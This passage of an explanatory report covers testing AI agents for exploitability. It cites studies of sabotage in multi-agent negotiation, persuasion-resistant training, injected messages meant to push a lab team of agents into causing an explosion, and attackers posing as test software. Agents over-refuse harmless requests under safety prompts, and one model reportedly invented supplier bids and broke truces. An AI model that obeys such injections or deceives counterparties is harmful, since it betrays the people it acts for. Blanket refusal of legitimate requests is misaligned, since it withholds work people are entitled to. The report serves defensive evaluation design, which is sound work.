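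By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, the honest parties gave the saboteur their lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of cases. This knowledge alone didn't significantly increase the number of agreements. The following results are for Grok 4.1 Fast in a setting where one honest party was a hard bargainer and the other three were more flexible:

| Trust scores | Agreements without advice on using them | Agreements with advice |
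|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | – |
| Always 0.5 | – | 49.0% |
| Random | – | 55.5% |
| Reputation formula | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| Model's own criteria | 45.0% | 68.5% |

The advice explained what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing deals and voting. With it, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points over the version without trust scores. The controls with fixed and random scores did worse, so the gain depended on the scores carrying real information. Sarker and colleagues also gave the advised agents the scores that the unadvised agents had formed. The agreement rate then rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, so the unadvised agents' main problem had been using the scores rather than forming them.

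Many negotiations without advice failed because an honest hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting an acceptable deal. Advised agents more often gave up on the saboteur's vote and sought four others. The benefit of advice depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained at most 16 points in this setting and showed no significant gain in another with two hard bargainers.

Agents can also distrust the wrong party. When Gemini used the five fixed measures, only 27% to 30% of its votes on proposals from low-trust parties concerned the saboteur, and most concerned honest hard bargainers. Agents also became less likely to accept a good offer from a party they distrusted.

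The saboteur's instructions stayed the same, and nobody trained it to earn trust. One that was trained to do so might behave well until an important project came up, then sabotage it. When the models chose their own criteria, they gave 73% to 77% of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise. A patient attacker could fake both when little was at stake. Sarker and colleagues leave adaptive adversaries to future work.

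### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

An agent can use trust scores to decide whom to believe, but a speaker's trustworthiness doesn't determine whether a particular answer is right. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) therefore trained models to judge the answer rather than the speaker, a method they called persuasion-balanced training (PBT).

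Two small models first argued about trivia questions. At each turn, the researchers generated several possible replies and continued the conversation from each one. A reply earned a point if it gave the right answer, plus a point for every right answer in the conversation that followed. A reply that only said "I disagree" could score well if it kept the conversation from settling on a mistake. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. In half the training examples the model should resist persuasion, and in the other half it should accept it.

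For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind of example. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B in conversations where the other speaker was wrong half the time and right half the time:

| Training | Kept a right answer | Adopted a correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Acceptance only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Both (PBT) | 80.4% | 68.7% |

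Training only for resistance made the model reject most honest corrections, which a test of resistance alone would not have shown. On a separate set of misleading arguments, resistance-only training cut the share of false claims that the model adopted from 60.8% to 15.1%, while PBT cut it to 22.7%. Some of the resistance-only models refused to answer questions, which also protects a model from being talked out of an answer.

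PBT's effect was clearest when someone asked the model whether it was sure. Accuracy then fell from 73% to 40% without PBT but stayed at 73% with it. PBT also helped when the 70-billion-parameter model worked with a weaker one. Without it, the pair's accuracy depended heavily on which model answered first, because the weaker model could make the stronger one less accurate.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced DuET-PD, later extended the idea of training on both misleading and corrective arguments beyond trivia. Its method raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on safety questions under misleading arguments from 4% to 77%. But newer methods haven't removed the trade-off. R-FT, which had the best overall score in the medical test described earlier, still rejected 40% of valid corrections.

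Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with about 96% accuracy whether a PBT model would change its answer, using the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the alternative. An attacker could therefore search for false claims that the model already rates as plausible, though this would work less well on questions where the model is confident and right. They didn't train a persuader against their finished models to test this.

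Training such an attacker is feasible. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a persuader with only three billion parameters on about 2,700 examples. The persuader became better at persuading both the Llama model it had practised on and models from two other families. It was still less persuasive than the strongest models, so a fair test of a defence should include both a trained persuader and a strong untrained one.

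### When suspicion gets in the way of work

A simpler defence is to tell an agent to be suspicious. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Each simulation began with a normal research task, and the researchers then sent one agent a message meant to make the team cause an explosion. This attack is closer to prompt injection than to bargaining, but the same problem arises whenever an agent has to decide whether to do what another agent asks.

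The researchers tried two kinds of defence, and in each simulation they gave all seven agents the same one. In some simulations, they added safety instructions to the agents' prompts. In others, they gave the agents a "vaccine", a false memory of having received a different malicious message and handled it safely. In a separate experiment, they gave agents requests that were unusual but harmless and counted how many they accepted. The figures are averages over five OpenAI models, the newest from August 2024:

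| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to stop such messages spreading | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions made the agents much less cooperative. The newest GPT-4o model in the study never caused an explosion with either instruction, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% with one and 17% with the other. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the instructions seemed to make explosions more common. The false memories provided similar protection on average with no measurable loss of cooperation, so security and cooperation don't always conflict. As concrete examples, the memories may have shown the agents what to refuse more precisely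 than a general warning did.

Whether a loss of cooperation is acceptable depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Suppose agents receive 10,000 unusual requests, of which 100 are attacks, and these rates apply. The instruction to beware would stop about 10 more attacks, but the agents would also refuse about 3,400 more harmless requests. Preventing 10 explosions would justify those refusals, but preventing 10 badly timed meetings would not.

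Peigné and colleagues wrote their 12 malicious messages in advance and acknowledge that their attacks were simple. They did not rewrite the messages to get past the false memories. An attacker who could experiment might find a request that looks nothing like the remembered one.

### Trading safety for profit

In poker, a player can stay close to equilibrium and be nearly impossible to exploit, or depart from it to profit from an opponent's mistakes and become easier to exploit in turn. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced the *restricted Nash response*, a way to choose strategies between these two extremes.

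The player starts with a model of its opponent, which may be wrong. It then solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as it can. The resulting policy is an ordinary equilibrium policy when $p$ is 0 and a best response to the model when $p$ is 1. For values in between, Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with the same or lower exploitability would win more against the modelled opponent than the resulting policy does.

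In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the model predicts that the opponent will always play rock. Solving the modified game gives these policies:

| Value of $p$ | Policy | Average win against always rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock a third of the time, paper the rest | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

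The middle policy earns two-thirds of the possible profit at a third of the risk. It never plays scissors, which loses to the predicted rock, but sometimes plays rock to protect against an opponent who switches to scissors. Playing always-paper in a third of the rounds and the uniform policy in the rest has the same exploitability of 0.33, but wins only 0.33 against always rock.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in limit Texas hold'em against a weak program called A60. On the scale used earlier, where a player who always folds loses 750 per hand, their approximate best response won 2,170 from A60. But it lost between 305 and 701 to each of the other seven programs, because it had learned to exploit mistakes they didn't make. A near-equilibrium program was safe but won only 93 from A60. A restricted Nash response won 582 from A60, and its results against the other programs ranged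 from a loss of 45 to a win of 63.

The researchers chose $p$ so that this policy's exploitability would be about 100. They had to calculate that figure in a simplified version of poker, which can greatly underestimate exploitability in the full game. The guarantee therefore covers every attacker in the simplified game but not every attacker in the full game.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, avoid this problem by working in games small enough for exact calculation. Their agent starts with an equilibrium policy and counts how often its opponent takes each action in similar situations. It treats a habit as a weakness only when the evidence shows a clear difference from equilibrium play. It then calculates restricted responses for several values of $p$. Before using any of these policies, it computes how much a best-responding opponent would win against it,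 and discards the policy if that amount exceeds a loss limit set by the user. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its expected loss above the limit.

Li and Huang tested this in Leduc poker, with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand. One attacker recomputed an exact best response every time the agent changed its policy, which is the strongest version of retraining. The agent's expected loss never exceeded about 0.06 chips a hand, compared with an average loss of 1.79 without the limit. Another attacker pretended to be weak, waited for the agent to start exploiting it, and then switched to a best response. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand with the limit and 1.25 without it.

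The agent gave up profit for this safety. Against 24 flawed opponents, it won an average of 0.21 chips a hand once it had settled on a policy, while a player who knew their policies exactly could have won 1.17. It profited reliably from only 13 of them. Part of the shortfall comes from the time it takes to be sure of a flaw. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires around a thousand observations, and an 800-hand match provides only tens for each kind of situation. Of 12 opponents with small flaws spread across their play, the agent tried to exploit one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000.

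A similar loss limit would be useful for an agent that buys office supplies, but nobody can compute the most damaging seller in a free-form negotiation. The owner would have to estimate the worst possible loss by training attackers, which gives only a lower bound on it. The owner can still set a firm limit on something simpler, such as the highest price the agent may pay. A limit of 100 on an item worth 100 stops the agent from paying 110, but a seller could still talk it into paying 99.

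## How should an exploitability test be designed and reported?

To find out how much a seller can gain while staying below a price cap, the owner has to let sellers try. Suppose the firm from the office-supplies example commissions such a test. The test's figures are invented, but the problems they illustrate also arise in published tests.

### Setting up the test

The tester first writes down the rules. Each negotiation is over one item, worth 100 to the firm and costing the seller 60. Each side may send up to ten messages, and either may walk away, which leaves both with 0. Sellers may bluff about rival buyers but may not pose as the firm or as the system running the test. Posing as either is prompt injection, so the tester tries it in a separate run.

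The rules also have to cover replies that can't be read as valid moves. In their profit-driven search, Wang and colleagues excluded any game in which a player gave such a reply. That keeps the focus on bargaining, but if a seller confuses the buying agent until it can't place an order, the firm still loses the deal. This test therefore counts an unreadable reply from the buyer as a failed deal.

The baseline is what the agent gains when it buys from an ordinary seller. The market price of 85 is a second check, in case the agent overpays every seller.

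The ordinary seller and the attackers run on the same strong language model and differ only in their prompts. The attackers may practise on a copy of the agent for up to 600 negotiations, but they can't read its instructions.

The test must give both kinds of seller the same number of chances. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of agents that review requests were unbalanced in this way. Their baseline runs ended at the reviewer's first decision, while the runs with influence continued after a rejection. A reviewer that ignored all arguments and approved 5% of requests at random would approve 5% at baseline but 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% if asked four times, so the influencer would seem to have had an effect.

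The search then tries 30 seller prompts in 20 practice negotiations each and keeps the most profitable one.

### How luck distorts the results

Suppose the 30 prompts are all equally good, and the seller's profit varies between negotiations with a standard deviation of 10. Each prompt's average over 20 negotiations then has a standard error of 10/√20 ≈ 2.24. The highest of 30 such averages lies about 2.04 standard errors above the true value, so the search produces an apparent gain of

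$$2.04 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 4.6$$

even though it has found nothing. Scoring the winner again on fresh negotiations removes this bias. Twenty fresh negotiations would still leave a margin of error of about 4.4 either way, while 400 would reduce it to about 1.

A tester can also miss a good attacker by chance. If one prompt earns on average 3 more per negotiation than the other 29, it will finish first only about 27% of the time. It is therefore better to run more practice negotiations with the top five prompts before choosing between them, and to count those negotiations as part of the budget. The result of a whole search also depends on chance, so the tester should repeat the search from the beginning a few times and report every result.

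Detecting rare losses takes many more trials. If an agent makes a ruinous deal once in 200 negotiations, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ trials is $1 - 0.995^n$. That is 10% for 20 trials, 63% for 200 and 95% for about 600. Even 600 trials give only a rough estimate of the rate, since three losses would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%.

The trials also have to differ from one another, because a tester would learn little about how the buying agent buys toner from six hundred negotiations over printer paper. When models in Foster's matching game kept choosing the first-listed option, their overall split looked like perfect randomizing because Foster had listed each option first half the time. The habit was visible only in the breakdown by prompt version. A tester of the buying agent should likewise vary the products and the wording, and report the results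 for each version separately.

### A curve instead of a single number

A search with a bigger budget usually finds a more profitable attacker, so a loss figure means little without the budget behind it. The tester should report the results at several budgets, each scored on fresh negotiations:

| Seller | Seller's average profit | Buyer's average gain | Buyer's shortfall | Failed deals | Deals above 100 | Highest price |
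|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.0 | 14.4 | – | 4% | 0% | 90 |
| Attacker, no practice | 25.0 | 13.4 | 1.0 | 4% | 0% | 92 |
| Attacker, 60 practice negotiations | 28.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 10% | 0% | 99 |
| Attacker, 600 practice negotiations | 29.6 | 2.4 | 12.0 | 20% | 2% | 140 |

The last 540 practice negotiations add only 0.8 per deal to the seller's profit but cost the buyer another 4.8, so reporting only the profit would understate the harm. The profit is still needed to judge whether any seller has a reason to run the search. If a practice negotiation costs 0.10 in computing fees, the full search of 600 costs 60 and pays for itself after 11 sales. Going from 60 practice negotiations to 600 pays off only after about 68 sales, so a small supplier might stop early.

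Average gains also hide failed deals. In the test, a fifth of the orders never arrive, yet the buyer's average gain of 2.4 is the same as if every deal had gone through at 97.6. Scoring the missing orders as 0 assumes that the firm can do without the item or easily buy it elsewhere. The average also hides the worst deals, and a firm might care more about a single purchase at 140 than about many at 97.

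If the shortfall is still rising at the largest search budget, a longer search would probably find a larger one. A flat curve is less informative, since the search may be stuck.

Prompt-injection testers already publish results of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document released with the model, reports how often attackers succeed within a given number of attempts:

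| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The actual figure is 20%, so some situations must be much easier to attack than others. The same pattern appears in a coding test, where an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The success rate per attempt is useful to someone defending against a single attempt, but someone facing a persistent attacker needs to know the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

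### Outcomes or a judge?

The buying test scores negotiations by price, which anyone can check. Wang and colleagues prefer to score outcomes because many of their most profitable messages would look harmless to a reader searching for attacks. A language model judging transcripts might miss those messages or be fooled by them, as the target was.

But some harm doesn't affect the price. If the agent reveals the firm's budget and still gets a good deal, the outcome score is high, but the next seller can use the information. A judge can notice the leak and can also explain how an attack worked. Smith and colleagues used language-model judges to find out whether influencers had followed their instructions, which an outcome score could not have measured.

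A judge is less useful for estimating how often something rare happens. Suppose 50 of 10,000 negotiations contain a damaging leak, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless negotiations. It will raise 45 correct alarms and 199 false ones. Before relying on a judge, a tester should therefore compare its verdicts with those of people who have read the same transcripts. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) made this comparison for scorers that follow fixed rules. It dropped one that agreed with the human reading only 76.9% of the time, below the 85% minimum set in advance. Another agreed in all 30 cases checked, though a scorer with an error rate of nearly 10% could also do that by chance.

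AI judges may also favour transcripts attributed to their own model family. For the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts after telling them that either Claude or another AI had written them. Opus 4.7 scored transcripts up to 0.4 points higher out of 10 when told that Claude had written them, while Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias. The same small model had written all the transcripts, so the test measured only the effect of the stated author.

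The main score in the buying test should therefore be based on price, while a judge checks for leaks and classifies the tactics. If the price-based score and the judge's findings conflict for a negotiation, a person should read it.

### Fixed attacks or a new search?

A fixed list of attacks is easy to rerun and lets testers try the same attacks on every model, so it suits comparisons and quick checks after an update. The prompt-injection figures in the table above come from such a list. The organisers of a public competition to hijack AI agents created it by keeping 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

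A fixed list of attacks becomes less useful as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting results on an older list because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A list can also be biased against the models used to develop its attacks. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results aren't directly comparable with the others because competition participants had practised on that model.

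An adaptive test searches for attacks that aren't on any existing list, but it takes more resources, and its results are harder to compare across targets because one search may go better than another. Tests called "adaptive" can also differ widely. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had developed its methods on earlier models before facing Opus 5, so its success rate may be low partly because old attacks transfer poorly.

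Anthropic calls its assumptions deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target's exact set-up and may be detected if they try repeatedly. This reasoning is fair for a private agent but weaker for one on general sale, since a seller can buy a copy and practise on it unobserved.

### Do results carry over to other tasks?

The buying agent's test score may not apply to other jobs it may have, such as arranging deliveries or handling complaints. Zaman and colleagues studied a related problem, whether a model that manipulates others in one task also does so in another. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 13,590 scenarios across six environments. They varied the model's incentives, how much it needed manipulation to succeed, and its instructions, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting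 it.

| Environment | The tested model's job | What counted as manipulation | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | State how much it values a resource, which decides its share | Overstating by more than 10% | The penalty for lying |
| Debate | Argue the false side of a question | Shifting the jurors' beliefs | The jurors' initial views |
| Village Commons | Contribute to a shared fund | Holding tokens back | Instructions |
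| Sales | Answer a buyer's questions | False or misleading answers | How defective the product was |
| Committee | Rate candidates while secretly tied to one | Overrating that candidate | How weak that candidate was |
| Inbox Triage | Sort messages under a hidden order to suppress a topic | Suppressing that topic | Instructions |

The researchers ranked the models in each environment by how much they manipulated when the instructions permitted it. Across the first five environments, the average correlation between two environments' rankings was only 0.055. Four of the ten pairs had negative correlations, and the highest correlation was 0.55.

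With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so the result for any single pair of tasks is weak evidence. The average over ten pairs is better evidence, since a strong general tendency to manipulate would probably have pushed it well above zero. But the tasks measured different things. Village Commons counted keeping one's own tokens as manipulation, even if the model misled nobody. The Committee score came from a private rating given before any discussion, so it couldn't record an effect on anyone else. Some of the disagreement between tasks may therefore come from how they were scored rather than from how the models behave.

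Zaman and colleagues also argue that telling a model it will be scored has little effect unless the score changes its payoff. Their results only partly support this. The Committee incentive had a substantial effect, and they give it as an example of a real reward, but according to the paper's list of prompts, it too was only a statement about how the model would be scored.

The study measured manipulators rather than their targets, but the language-model targets in the profit-driven search also ranked differently from game to game. The firm therefore shouldn't assume that an agent that buys well will also handle complaints well. In the Sales results, the models gave more false answers when the product was defective, so the buying test should also include sellers of defective products, who have the strongest motive to lie.

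### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one spending real money. It might look harder for tricks, and so seem safer than it is, or bargain carelessly because nothing is at stake. Zaman and colleagues didn't measure whether their models recognised the tests, and they note that this limitation is widespread in research on manipulation.

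There is some evidence that models reason about being tested. In a simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.8 considered what punishments the simulation might contain and turned down a price-fixing deal as risky and probably against the rules, according to the post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, reports that Anthropic noticed the model remarked more often than recent models on being tested, though another measurement suggested the opposite.

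An attacker can exploit a target's suspicion that it is being tested. In the trade game, some of Wang and colleagues' attackers posed as the test software and told the target that quick acceptance would raise its score. This message was partly true, because the target was in a test, and it might fail in an ordinary purchase. But other attackers posed as a marketplace's compliance office, which could exist in real trade. A tester who finds a successful "test software" message should rewrite it as something a real seller could send and check whether it still works.

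The tester can also run the same attackers in two randomly assigned settings, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a seller named "Supplier A", and one copied from the firm's past orders. If the shortfall is 12 in the first and 6 in the second, recognising the test probably affects the agent's behaviour a great deal. A small difference is less conclusive, because the agent may have recognised both settings as tests. A limited trial with real orders, with the firm's own staff playing some of the sellers, would be a better check.

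### When the result expires

A test result applies to one version of an agent, and an update can make the model easier to exploit even if it improves the model in other ways. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic removed part of the training it had used for Opus 4.7 because that part had contributed to dishonesty. Opus 4.8 behaved better in the vending simulation but was "more susceptible to scammers" and worse at negotiating. Each model started with $500. After a simulated year of running the business at the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 had $10,937 and Opus 4.8 had $2,992.

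A high final balance doesn't prove that an agent is hard to exploit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test that includes hostile suppliers, but the headline score is a single balance averaged over five runs. That balance combines losses to scammers with the effects of stocking and pricing and any gains from cheating others, so it can't show why two scores differ. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a record on the benchmark while inventing supplier bids and breaking truces.

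The firm should rerun the saved attacks on the same day as any update to the model, its instructions or its tools, then run a new search for attacks. The report should identify the exact version tested. Zaman and colleagues' list of models gives the identifier of GPT-5 for GPT-5.5 and that of DeepSeek V3.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it is unclear which versions the results describe.

### What laboratories and official evaluators test

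Anthropic's 2026 system cards cover prompt injection in much more depth than bargaining. The agentic safety tests for Opus 5 cover malicious use, online influence campaigns and prompt injection, and the card's table of contents lists no section on manipulation by other agents in a negotiation. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same three areas in September. The influence test measures how well a model could run a campaign aimed at people, not how easily another agent could exploit the model. The card for Opus 4.8 does discuss losses to other agents when it explains the vending results.

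Government evaluators have taken a similar approach. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped build the prompt-injection list, and members of both took part in the research by Dziemian and colleagues. The Opus 5 card's sections on the UK institute's own tests cover cyberattacks and the model's alignment. The institute is more closely connected to research on manipulation between agents through the study by Smith and colleagues. One of the study's co-authors works at the institute, and the study runs on the institute's testing software.

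Extending the shared prompt-injection test to bargaining would be fairly simple because the test already has common scenarios and reports results at several attacker budgets. A bargaining version would need an agreed outside option and an ordinary counterparty for each scenario, and it would report how much the target lost instead of whether the attack succeeded.
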